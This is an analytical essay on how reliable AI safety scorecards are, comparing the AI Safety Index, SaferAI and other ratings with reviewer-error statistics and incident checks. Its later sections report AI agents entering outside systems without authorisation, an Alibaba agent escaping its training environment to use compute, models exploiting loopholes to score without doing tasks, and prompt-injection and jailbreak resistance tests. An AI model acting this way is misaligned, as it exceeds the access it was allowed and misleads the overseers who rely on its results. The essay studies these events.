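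Better evidence comes from comparing two scorecards other than the AI Safety Index. SaferAI and the White House study, which have no authors in common, both rated Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. These eight companies make 28 pairs. The two rankings agree on the order of 23 pairs and disagree on three. In the other two pairs, the companies tied on one of the scorecards. Tau, adjusted for ties, is 0.74, and chance would produce a value that far from zero only about 1% of the time.

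However, much of this agreement comes from the easy cases, NVIDIA and Cohere, which are last on both scorecards. Tau for the other six companies is 0.5. Two of the three disagreements are about Meta, which SaferAI places above Google and Microsoft. The third is about Anthropic and OpenAI, with OpenAI ahead by one question out of 30 in the White House study and Anthropic ahead by one percentage point in SaferAI's ratings.

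Stanford's ranking looks less like the others. It puts xAI and Mistral in the bottom group, in line with their Fs in the July index, but puts DeepSeek, which also got an F, in the middle group with Anthropic. Google ranks ahead of OpenAI. The five Frontier Model Forum members that Stanford scored are all in the middle, whereas the forum's six members took the top six places in the White House study. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one.

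### Shared evidence

The AI Safety Index draws on SaferAI's work, so the two may give similar ratings for that reason. For the Index's Safety Frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and refers to evidence that SaferAI supplied, though the Institute's own reviewers give the grades. The connection goes back at least to the July 2025 edition, for which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a file called *Indicator Risk Governance*, with criteria numbered as in SaferAI's paper and percentage scores for five companies. On having an executive risk officer, both the file and the paper give Anthropic 75% and the other four companies 0%.

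This overlap doesn't explain the agreement between the two rankings, because it affects only one of the index's six domains. Averaging the July letter grades for the other five gives 2.52 for Anthropic, 2.06 for OpenAI, 1.94 for Google DeepMind, 0.92 for Meta and 0.34 for xAI. The order is the same, and tau is still 0.8.

The ratings may also be linked in subtler ways. All the raters read many of the same public documents, and a reviewer for the index may know SaferAI's published scores. The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research in the index's Existential Safety domain. AI Lab Watch's scores of 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta therefore support the index's view of those two companies, but aren't fully independent evidence.

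### Why Google DeepMind and Meta change places

Stelling and colleagues noticed that they ranked Meta and Google DeepMind differently from the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch, and they attributed this to what each scorecard covers. Meta's framework describes specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and makes more detailed promises about monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion. For example, it says the company may update its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) if it thinks this necessary. The other two scorecards also consider things like published safety research, which SaferAI leaves out.

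The July index casts some doubt on this plausible explanation. If coverage were the whole reason, the institute's reviewers should have put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind in the Safety Frameworks domain, where they assessed the same kind of document using SaferAI's own indicators. Instead, they gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. They may have read newer documents, since both companies had revised their frameworks by then, or they may have judged the same promises differently.

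The difference is also tiny in SaferAI's ratings. With 65 criteria, the average criterion is worth about 1.5% of the total, so moving one from 25% to 50% adds roughly 0.4 percentage points. Two or three such changes would reverse a one-point lead. The index puts the two companies 0.69 points apart on a 4.3-point scale, a much larger gap. The two scorecards rank the companies in opposite order, but SaferAI's ranking is less certain.

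### What sustainability ratings suggest

Investors have faced a similar problem for years, because agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record often disagree. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six of these agencies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation between credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's is above 0.9.

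Credit raters have an easier job in one respect, because they are all trying to predict whether a borrower will repay, and the outcome eventually becomes known. There is no comparable test of whether a company was "sustainable", or of most of what AI scorecards assess.

The correlation between the July index and SaferAI's scores is 0.87 for the five companies they share, closer to the correlation between credit ratings than to that between sustainability ratings. With only five companies, though, a standard approximation gives a 95% range from about zero to 0.99, which includes both. For the eight companies that SaferAI shares with the White House study, the correlation is 0.85, with a range from about 0.35 to 0.97. The AI scorecards probably agree about as well as sustainability ratings do, and perhaps a good deal better, but there are too few companies to be sure.

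Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon traced the agencies' disagreement to its causes. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories so that they could see when two agencies were assessing the same thing. Differences in measurement, where both agencies include a category but score the company differently, accounted for 56% of the disagreement. Differences in scope, where one agency includes a category that another leaves out, accounted for 38%, and differences in the weight agencies give each category accounted for only 6%.

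Five AI companies are too few to do that calculation convincingly, but the same causes are visible in the scorecards, most obviously differences in scope. SaferAI considers only frameworks, which make up four of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index and a sixth of its score. A third of Stanford's indicators cover data, computing power and other inputs, which the index hardly touches. Scope also determines which companies appear. Mistral and Z.ai promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks and didn't, so SaferAI has nothing to score, while the index gives Mistral an F and Z.ai a D-. SaferAI's table therefore doesn't show that they did worse on frameworks than Cohere, which is last with 8%.

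SaferAI and the AI Safety Index measure whistleblower protection differently, and they rank xAI and OpenAI in opposite orders. SaferAI gives xAI 75% for its framework's promise to protect staff who report violations. It gives OpenAI 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but doesn't promise protection from retaliation. The AI Safety Index gives OpenAI a C and xAI an F for Governance and Accountability, a category in which three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. The index looks at the policies themselves, whether the public can read them, and how the company has treated staff who spoke up.

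Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company overall tended to give it better marks in particular categories. AI scorecards could have a similar bias, since the graders know which company they are grading. Anthropic leads five of the six domains in the July index, but the published averages don't show whether it is better in all five or whether its reputation in one helped its grade in another.

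The weights given to each heading can change the order of companies with close scores, but they matter little when scores are far apart. Google DeepMind outscores Meta under only one of SaferAI's four headings, risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. That heading covers what a company will do about a risk, such as securing its model or blocking misuse. SaferAI ranks Meta higher overall, but a reader who cares most about safeguards could reverse that order by counting risk treatment for 40% of the total instead of 25% and splitting the rest equally. Google DeepMind would then lead by 21.8% to 21.0%.

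## How small a difference between developers can the grades show?

The AI Safety Index can separate two companies if their overall scores differ by at least about 0.35 points in the best case, or about 0.87 in the worst. Both figures rest on an assumption about how much reviewers disagree, which the Future of Life Institute doesn't publish. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so it is clearly ahead only if the best case is very nearly right.

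### How far graders disagree

The Future of Life Institute's tables give averages without a range or standard deviation, as they did in December 2025. An average of C+ could come from five reviewers who all chose a C+, or from two who chose an A and three who chose a D+.

Alaga and colleagues suggested that anyone surveying experts with their rubric could report the variance of the grades. They also expected graders to have the most trouble with the middle of the scale, where differences in quality are less pronounced. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all fall in that middle range.

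The scorecards built from yes-or-no questions do publish how often their graders agree. In the first edition of Stanford's index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), two researchers agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 scores. The agreement rate was 85.3% in 2024, and Wan and colleagues report agreement on 89.4% of 1,300 scores for 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reports agreement on 75.6% of 480 scores.

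Two people who answered yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so these rates make the agreement look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. The 2023 index had a kappa of 0.67, which is "substantial" by a common convention. The White House study also describes its agreement as substantial, but it reports only the raw rate. If both scorers answered yes as often as in the final scores (53.3% of the time), kappa would be about 0.51, which is "moderate" by the same convention.

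Agreement rates also give a rough idea of how much a company's total depends on who scored it. In the White House study, the two scorers disagreed on about seven of each company's 30 questions. If each disagreement was equally likely to go either way, their totals for a company would typically differ by 2.7 questions, or 9 percentage points. The final scores are probably more accurate than that difference suggests, because all four authors discussed every disagreement, but OpenAI's one-question lead over Anthropic is still very weak evidence that it did better. The same calculation for Stanford's 2025 index gives a typical difference of about 3 points out of 100. The gaps between its three groups of companies are far larger than that, so a different scorer would hardly have changed the groups.

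Stelling and colleagues give no agreement rate for SaferAI's ratings. Their reviewers went over the first scorer's work "until disagreements were minimal", which makes the scores more consistent but doesn't show what a separate team would have decided. They acknowledge that the boundary between a 25% and a 50% isn't always sharp. Suppose a separate team's scores differed from SaferAI's on a quarter of the 65 scores, by 25 points each, up or down at random. A company's total would typically change by about 1.6 percentage points, and two companies would have to be more than 4 points apart for the difference to mean much. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) would still be clearly ahead of everyone else, but not of each other. Among the six companies between 16% and 21%, only Meta's lead over xAI and NVIDIA would be large enough to meet that threshold.

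### Real differences and noise

Agreement on single items isn't enough to show that a total is reliable. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational statistics, has methods for estimating the reliability of the total directly.

Suppose several teachers mark the arithmetic scripts of Ana, Ben and their classmates. A teacher who is equally strict with everybody doesn't affect the comparison. A teacher who can't read Ben's sevens and marks only him down does, and so does a paper that happens to be full of the fractions Ella has just practised. The theory estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from each of these sources. It then calculates a coefficient:

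variance of real differences ÷ (variance of real differences + variance of the error in the averages)

The coefficient runs from 0, where the gaps between pupils are all noise, to 1, where other teachers and other papers would give the same gaps. Using more teachers or papers reduces the error and raises the coefficient.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, applied this to AI models. He tested six models on four safety benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal of harmless requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs built around a model, for example to split a task between several copies of it. He then asked how reliable a single safety score would be if it averaged all these results.

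The coefficient of 0.251 implies that the real differences between the models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 for the error in their averages. About 59% of the variance came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. Scaffolds also made models harder to compare. On the same sycophancy questions, a scaffold that split up the task lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

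The 95% interval around 0.251 runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the composite could be worthless or very good. The interval is wide mainly because the calculation used only five models, since Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy results. The estimate also depends heavily on which data are included. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to zero on the data before exclusions. Gringras would expect only 0.51 with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks. He concludes that nobody should base a decision to deploy a model on one composite score. He also asks for an independent replication, partly because he built his tests mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested.

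The AI Safety Index is a different kind of composite because experts grade companies on many kinds of evidence, and only four of its 37 indicators are benchmark results. A company that does well in one of its domains usually does well in the others, which is much less true of these benchmarks. Treating the six domains as a sample of those the institute might have chosen gives a coefficient of 0.97 for the July letter grades, with an interval of roughly 0.91 to 0.99.

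Reviewers would produce the same pattern if they let a general opinion of each company affect all its grades, and the coefficient would include that effect as if it were a real difference between companies.

### A margin of error for the July scores

The following estimate assumes that five of the seven reviewers grade each domain, and that their grades for the same company in that domain have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, or about two steps on the letter scale (such as from a C to a B-). This figure excludes differences in how strict reviewers are overall, because those don't change the gaps between companies.

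The average of five reviewers then has a standard error of 0.7 / √5 = 0.31 in each domain. If a reviewer's errors in one domain are independent of those in another, averaging the six domains reduces this to 0.31 / √6 = 0.13. The difference between two companies' grades includes the errors in both, so its standard error is 0.13 × √2 = 0.18. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a difference has to be at least 1.96 times its standard error, which is 0.35 points.

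But a reviewer who admires Anthropic's research might grade the company too generously in every domain, and averaging the six domains would not remove that error. If all errors carry over completely from one domain to the next, the standard error of a company's score stays at 0.31, and two companies have to differ by 0.87 points to be told apart.

Nobody outside the institute knows whether 0.7 is right, so the table also gives results for a panel that agrees more and one that agrees less. Nine companies form 36 pairs.

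| Standard deviation between reviewers | Gap needed, independent errors | Pairs separated | Gap needed, errors carried across domains | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 33 of 36 | 0.50 | 24 of 36 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 29 of 36 | 0.87 | 18 of 36 |
| 1.0 | 0.51 | 24 of 36 | 1.24 | 14 of 36 |

With a margin of 0.35, Anthropic is ahead of every other company in the July scores, though its lead over OpenAI exceeds the margin by only 0.03. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too close to separate. Both are ahead of Meta, and Meta is ahead of all five companies below it. Among those five, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are each ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral, and the other six pairs are too close to separate.

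With a margin of 0.87, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are indistinguishable, and all three are ahead of the bottom five companies. Meta is behind Anthropic and OpenAI but not clearly behind Google DeepMind, and it is clearly ahead only of Mistral. No other difference is large enough to separate two companies.

These margins apply when a reader chose the two companies before looking at the grades. Someone who compares all 36 pairs will find some differences by luck. Tukey's method keeps the chance of even one false difference in the whole table at 5%. It raises the margins to 0.56 and 1.37, and the number of pairs that differ by more than the margin falls to 22 and 12. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is then smaller than the margin even with independent errors, but its lead over Google DeepMind is still larger.

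### Which margin is closer to the truth?

The published letters put a rough limit on the independent part of the error. Predicting each domain letter from the company's average grade and the domain's average grade leaves differences with a standard deviation of about 0.40. These differences reflect each company's real strengths and weaknesses as well as independent errors, so the errors can't be much larger than 0.40 per domain. With five reviewers, that means a standard deviation between reviewers of at most about 0.9 and a margin of at most about 0.46. The assumed standard deviation of 0.7 is within this limit, but the limit applies only to errors that differ between domains.

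Some carry-over is likely, since Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found it in sustainability ratings. But a margin of 0.87 is somewhat too high, because it would require the same five people to grade all six domains, and the institute assigns domains by expertise. If seven reviewers shared the work evenly, full carry-over would give a margin of about 0.73.

With a standard deviation of 0.7, Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI is clear only if the correlation between a reviewer's errors in any two domains is below about 0.03. Its 0.65-point lead over Google DeepMind remains clear until the correlation reaches about 0.47. So Anthropic is probably ahead of Google DeepMind, but its lead over OpenAI could easily come from the choice of reviewers.

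Eight companies appear in both of the latest two editions, which allows another check. If the companies had not changed, any difference between each company's December and July scores would be error. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.26, which implies a standard error of about 0.19 in each edition. That is between 0.13 and 0.31, but it is hard to interpret. It is too high to the extent that some companies did change. Six reviewers also served on both panels, and any lasting opinion they had of a company cancels out when its two scores are compared, so the estimate misses that source of error.

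The leaders' overall scores hardly changed. Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66, OpenAI from 2.31 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind from 2.08 to 2.01. But Anthropic's letter grade changed in all six domains. It fell from a B to a C+ in Risk Assessment and from an A- to a B+ in Information Sharing, and rose by one step in each of the other four. Its overall score is therefore much steadier than its grade in any one domain, and the grades are much weaker evidence that Anthropic's risk assessment got worse in 2026 than that Anthropic is ahead of Meta.

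The error probably also varies by company. Nobody can give less than an F, so reviewers who think badly of Mistral have little room to disagree. The margin for companies near the bottom may therefore be smaller than 0.35. But their scores are also closer together, so a smaller margin doesn't necessarily make them easier to tell apart.

### How many levels can the scores separate?

Educational testing has a formula for the number of levels a test can distinguish, given its error margin. The separation ratio is the standard deviation of the real differences divided by the standard error of a score, and the number of levels is (4 × separation ratio + 1) / 3. The formula is based on the idea that most of those rated fall within a range four standard deviations wide, which error widens slightly, and that two levels are distinct if their centres are three standard errors apart.

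The nine July scores have a standard deviation of 0.85, but part of that spread is error. Subtracting the error variance from the total variance gives the real variance. If the errors are independent, the real standard deviation is √(0.85² − 0.13²) = 0.84. The separation ratio, which is the real standard deviation divided by the error, is then about 6.5, and the scores can separate about nine levels. If errors carry over completely, the real standard deviation is 0.79, the ratio is 2.5, and the scores can separate between three and four levels.

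| | Independent errors | Errors carried across domains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a score | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Separation ratio | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Separable levels | About 9 | 3 to 4 |

Although there were nine levels for nine companies in July, some levels had several companies and others had none. Three companies were near the top of the range, five were within 0.55 points of each other at the bottom, and Meta was in between. The formula assumes instead that companies are spread over the range in something like a bell curve.

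The result also depends on which companies are compared, because the wide spread comes mostly from the weak ones. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alone, the same formula gives between three and four levels if errors are independent, and only one if errors carry over. An engineer with job offers from all three would get a useful ranking from the grades only if the errors are independent.

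Gringras's coefficient of 0.251 corresponds to a separation ratio of 0.58, or about one level. The top of his interval, 0.879, corresponds to about four levels.

### What the letters lose

The institute prints a score next to each overall letter grade, but the letter is quoted more widely. In July, 31 of the 36 pairs of developers received different letters. The five pairs that shared a letter were OpenAI and Google DeepMind (C), Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (D-), and the three pairs among xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral (F).

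Giving developers the same letter lost very little information, because all five pairs that share a letter were less than 0.35 points apart, too close for their scores to separate them reliably. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, at 0.88 and 0.87, certainly belong together. The letters separate developers slightly more than the scores justify, since they put xAI below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on gaps of 0.23 and 0.22 points. If errors carry over fully, 13 of the 31 separations are smaller than the margin.

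Letter grades can exaggerate small differences between companies and hide larger ones. The Future of Life Institute rounds scores down to a letter, so a difference of 0.01 can change a grade. In December 2025, it gave DeepSeek a D for 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud a D- for 0.98, a gap of 0.04. In the same edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, although their scores were 0.36 apart, nine times as far. By July, the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI had grown by only 0.02, yet they had different letters.

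Five of the nine July scores are within 0.05 points of a boundary.

| Company | Score | Nearest boundary | Chance of a different letter from a new panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.7 (B-) | 38% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.3 (C+) | 45% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.0 (C) | 48% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.3 (D+) | 44% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.0 (D) | 25% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 1.0 (D) | 25% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.7 (D-) | 35% |
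| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.7 (D-) | 4% |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.7 (D-) | Under 1% |

The last column uses the smaller standard error of 0.13 and assumes that the published scores are exactly right. Even then, a new panel reading the same evidence would change the letters of two or three companies on average. Google DeepMind has about an even chance of keeping its C. Mistral is very likely to keep its F, partly because an F covers scores from 0 to 0.7, about twice the range of any other letter.

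Averaged over many companies, using letters instead of scores adds a modest amount of error. Replacing a score with a letter about 0.33 points wide adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the reviewer error is 0.13, this raises the total error to 0.16, an increase of about a quarter. If the reviewer error is 0.31, the increase is only about 5%. The letters are therefore precise enough to compare Anthropic with Alibaba Cloud, but not to judge a change as small as OpenAI's.

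### Indicators that separate nobody

A scorecard with many indicators can still separate companies poorly if they all get the same result on most indicators. The White House study covers 16 companies, which form 120 pairs. A question separates 64 of those pairs if eight companies pass and eight fail, but only 15 if one company fails and the rest pass, and all 15 of those pairs include the company that failed.

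All 16 companies passed the questions on reporting their models' capabilities and on joining a forum for sharing information, and none passed the one on helping citizens understand AI. These three questions count for a tenth of the total but don't separate any of the companies. Every company except Apple passed the question on reporting inappropriate uses of their models, so that question only separates Apple from the other 15.

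SaferAI's ratings have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. All twelve companies scored 0% or 10% on having a process for discovering new categories of risk. None scored above 10% on using the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make an AI model misbehave) to model how harm could occur. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. These criteria lower every company's total but do little to distinguish the companies from one another.

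Human uplift trials test how much a model helps people to cause harm. In December, the institute behind the AI Safety Index noted that even Anthropic had left one out of its latest round of risk assessment. If none of the nine companies in the index runs such a trial, the indicator for these trials can't distinguish between them, however important the trials are.

The institute doesn't publish grades for single indicators, but the domain letters show where the index separates companies best.

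| Domain | Pairs with different letters, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 34 of 36 |
| Current Harms | 32 of 36 |
| Information Sharing | 31 of 36 |
| Governance and Accountability | 30 of 36 |
| Risk Assessment | 27 of 36 |
| Existential Safety | 20 of 36 |

Existential Safety is last because six of the nine companies got an F, and those six alone make 15 pairs with the same grade. The overall score uses the exact averages behind the Fs, which may differ slightly. Two companies with an F in a domain can differ by at most 0.7 points there, which changes the gap between their overall scores by less than 0.12 points.

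An indicator that every company fails can't help a reader choose between them now. It can still show that current practice is inadequate, and it would start to distinguish between companies as soon as one of them improved.

### When fewer grades inform better

Coarse grades sound like a pure loss of information, but economists have found two situations in which they work better than exact scores.

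The first concerns effort. In *Grading Exams* (2010), Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos consider students who care mainly about their rank. Suppose a strong student gets 80 without working, while a weaker one gets 50 without working and 65 with a lot of work. If the teacher publishes exact marks, the strong student is always ahead, so neither gains a place by working. If every mark from 60 to 89 is a B, the weaker student can work and get the same grade as the strong one who doesn't, so the strong student has to work for an A to stay ahead. They show that when students differ a lot in ability, the best absolute grading scheme is always coarse.

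The theory partly fits, because AI companies differ a lot and the institute wants to put reputational pressure on them. But the effect depends on people seeing only the letter grades, and the institute also publishes scores to two decimal places. Anthropic can point to its 0.38 lead whatever the letters are. The theory also explains how to make those graded work harder, which is a different aim from telling readers how good they are.

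In *Coarse Grades* (2018), Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen consider a certifier that companies can choose to avoid. A mediocre company may prefer no grade to an exact and unflattering one, and the public then learns nothing about it. The company may take part if the grades are broader, because it would share a grade with better companies.

An invented example shows how this can outweigh the lost detail. Suppose companies are spread evenly between 0 and 100 in quality, the public values each at its expected quality, and being assessed is as bad for a company as losing 20 points. With exact scores, only companies above 40 take part, so the public can't tell any of the bottom 40% apart. A company at 40 would end up with 40 − 20 = 20 if assessed, the same as if it stayed out, because the public values unassessed companies at their average quality of 20.

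Now suppose the certifier gives a single grade to every company between 20 and 40, and exact scores to companies above 40. A company at 20 is valued at 30, the average for its grade, which leaves it with 10 after the cost. Staying out would also give it 10, the average of the companies below it. Every company above 20 now takes part. The public's average squared error about a company's quality falls from 53 to 13, even though the certifier reports less about each company in the new grade.

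This argument is a weak reason for the AI Safety Index to use letters, because companies can't avoid being graded. xAI didn't answer the July survey and got an F anyway. The survey is voluntary, so a company with mediocre whistleblowing rules might be more willing to answer if the public saw only a letter. But the institute publishes the answers in full, so a letter grade doesn't hide them.

The argument fits SaferAI's ratings better. A company that publishes a weak safety framework can get a score like Cohere's 8%, while one that publishes none gets no score. A single low grade for all weak frameworks might be less discouraging than an exact percentage. However, this benefit shrinks as more companies have to produce a framework anyway, under California's law or the EU code.

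## Do the grades measure safety or disclosure?

The AI Safety Index mostly grades the safety practices that companies disclose. Reviewers judge the content of what a company publishes as well as the amount, so the grades measure more than openness. But a company with good practices would still get a poor grade if it published little about them. Nobody has shown that companies with better grades cause less harm, and the most obvious test gives the opposite result.

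### How credit raters check a scale

A credit rater can test its grades by waiting a year or more to see which borrowers default. If the scale has discriminatory power, most of the defaults come from borrowers with the lowest grades.

Suppose a rater gives eight borrowers grades from A to D, and two of them default in the following year.

| Grade | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
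| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

One common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter had a worse grade than a randomly chosen survivor, counting a tie as half. Two defaulters and six survivors make 12 pairs. The defaulter with a D had a worse grade than five survivors and the same grade as one, which counts as 5.5. The defaulter with a B had a worse grade than the two As and the same grade as the other B, which counts as 2.5. The AUC is therefore 8 / 12, or 0.67.

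The accuracy ratio uses a different curve, which plots the share of all defaults found so far as we go through the borrowers from the worst grade to the best. The two Ds are a quarter of the borrowers and account for half the defaults. The Cs add none, and the Bs add the rest. The area under this curve is 0.625. Random grades would give 0.5 on average, and perfect grades, with both defaulters at the very bottom, would give 0.875. The accuracy ratio is (0.625 − 0.5) / (0.875 − 0.5) = 0.33, so these grades are a third of the way from random to perfect.

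The accuracy ratio and the AUC contain the same information, as Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche showed in *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems* (2003). *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves when the number of defaults is small* (2009) gives the accuracy ratio for continuous scores as 2 × AUC − 1. The same formula works here, with ties counted as half. A ratio of 1 means that every defaulter had a worse grade than every survivor, and −1 means that every defaulter had a better grade than every survivor.

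Even with real defaults, the result can mislead. *Testing rating accuracy* (2003), by the same three authors, suggests that the usual error estimates need around 50 defaults. Lingo and Winkler's *Discriminatory power* confirms that both measures also depend on which borrowers are in the sample. A scale that can tell Anthropic from Mistral but not from OpenAI would get a better accuracy ratio in a sample with many companies like Mistral.

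If the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings are wrong about a company in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the error. The "shadow ratings" used by banks have the same weakness. According to Deutsche Bundesbank's *Monthly Report* (2003), many banks with too few defaults to work with build these models, which adopt the credit assessments of outside rating agencies.

A good substitute for default would be a clear event that becomes public whether or not the company wants it to. It would have to happen after the grading, and companies would need to be roughly equally exposed to it.

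### The 2026 incidents as a test

The Future of Life Institute already collects safety incidents, but the ones in its July report can't be used to validate the July grades. Reviewers read them before grading, so the grades already reflect them. All nine companies also have at least one entry, which leaves no incident-free company for comparison. The entries also vary greatly, and include lawsuits over deaths, sexualised images of children, an unsecured database, and, in Mistral's case, the theft of its own source code.

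The first problem does not apply to later incidents. After the index's evidence cutoff on 3 June 2026, its four highest-graded companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) each disclosed or confirmed that their AI agents had entered outside systems without authorisation.

This test assumes that none of the other five companies had such an incident. The four companies with incidents and the five without form 20 pairs, and in every pair the company with the incident had the better score, so the AUC is 0 and the accuracy ratio is −1. Four companies drawn at random from the nine would have a 1 in 126 chance of being the top four, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

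But these four companies share more than good grades. They probably run far more agents than Mistral or Z.ai does, which gives them more opportunities for something to go wrong. Their agents may also be more capable, and an agent has to be fairly capable to get into someone else's system. A company that tests its agents heavily gives them more chances to misbehave and has more staff watching when they do, but it also has to be willing to tell the public what they did.

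An invented example shows how much these differences can matter. Company A's agents cause one incident per million tasks, and company B's cause ten. A's agents carry out 20 million tasks and B's carry out 500,000, so A has 20 incidents and B has five. A notices and discloses 90% of its incidents, while B does so for only 20%. The public therefore hears of 18 incidents at A and one at B, even though B's agents cause incidents at ten times the rate.

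The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the other five companies had no incidents. A single undisclosed incident at Mistral would change the accuracy ratio from −1 to −0.6, and one each at Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek would change it to −0.14. An incident at Alibaba shows how easily incidents could go undisclosed. Before the July edition, one of its agents reached outside its environment during training and used computing power, neither of which it had been instructed to do. The company's firewall detected this, rather than the research team, and the public knows about it because the researchers described it in a paper. Reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed it".

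Adding Alibaba to the four later cases hardly changes the result, because it ranks sixth of nine. Only one of the 20 pairs is then in the right order (Alibaba scored 0.01 less than Z.ai), and the accuracy ratio is −0.9.

Explaining away a bad result like this is risky, because a defender of the grades could use the same excuses for any number of incidents. The excuses would fail if companies had to report every incident and the highest-graded ones still had more incidents per task than the others. That comparison requires reliable figures for how many tasks each company's agents carry out. It would also be slow, because at four incidents every six months, a rater would wait more than six years for 50, and by then the companies' practices would have changed.

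The incidents show that a C+ does not mean a company is less likely to be involved in a serious incident than a company with an F. The index grades how careful a company is, but the danger also depends on what its models can do and how widely it uses them. The incidents are also consistent with the institute's view that even the leading companies' practices are far from adequate.

### Tests that outsiders run

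Independent tests of models avoid some of these problems, because every model faces the same questions and the company can't withhold the result. They are still an imperfect substitute for the index, because they show how a model behaves and the index grades the company that made it.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI ranked the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models first, then Google's, then xAI's, which fits the order of the July grades.

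The results from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, are more mixed. Whitehead reports that Gray Swan's tracker measures, among other things, how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so 4.1% of the time. The rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash were 50.9% and 62.8%. But when Gray Swan tested whether models obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, Google's newer Gemini 4 models did best, with Anthropic's close behind. Anthropic does well on both tests. Google DeepMind would rank below xAI on the first and at the top on the second, so the results can't confirm its C grade.

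In a wider comparison, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) uses public evidence to score ten models from 0 to 1 on each of seven indicators. Eight of the models come from companies in the July index, so those companies' grades can be compared with how well their models resist repeated attempts to get past their safeguards.

| Company | July index score | Model | Resistance over 100 attempts |
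|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-5.3 | 0.40 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 3 | 0.35 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Llama 4 | 0.52 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Qwen 3.5 | 0.22 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4 | 0.22 (estimated) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.15 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Mistral Large 3 | 0.48 |

The eight companies make 28 pairs. The two columns put 17 of them in the same order and 10 in the opposite order, with one tie, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.25. Without Mistral, tau rises to about 0.57. So the grades are somewhat related to this kind of robustness, but Mistral is a big exception, and Meta does better than its D+ suggests.

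This evidence is weak because Ulurmak and Kurban estimated 13 of their 70 basic scores and the underlying tests differed from model to model. They say the table isn't a ranking. They mainly recommend that raters report what a company discloses about its governance separately from how its models behave, because a company can do well on one and poorly on the other.

Four benchmarks of this general kind already feed into the index's Current Harms domain, but some benchmark developers have doubts about such tests. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said they relied on other methods, such as red-teaming and user feedback, for their own safety evaluations. One participant, who works on mental health, said even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Five interviews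 can't show how common these views are, but they are a reason not to judge everything else by benchmark scores. The Future of Life Institute itself calls benchmark performance a floor.

### Is the index really a transparency index?

The simplest evidence that the grades measure disclosure comes from the Information Sharing domain. Apart from ties, its July letter grades put the nine companies in the same order as the overall ranking, so someone who knew only how openly the companies share information could have predicted that ranking.

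But Information Sharing counts for a sixth of the overall score, so some agreement between the two is inevitable. A fairer test compares the letter grades in each domain with the average of the other five. The table shows this comparison for all 36 pairs of companies.

| Domain | Same order as the other five | Opposite order | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| Information Sharing | 31 | 0 | 5 |
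| Governance and Accountability | 29 | 0 | 7 |
| Current Harms | 26 | 5 | 5 |
| Risk Assessment | 25 | 2 | 9 |
| Existential Safety | 20 | 0 | 16 |

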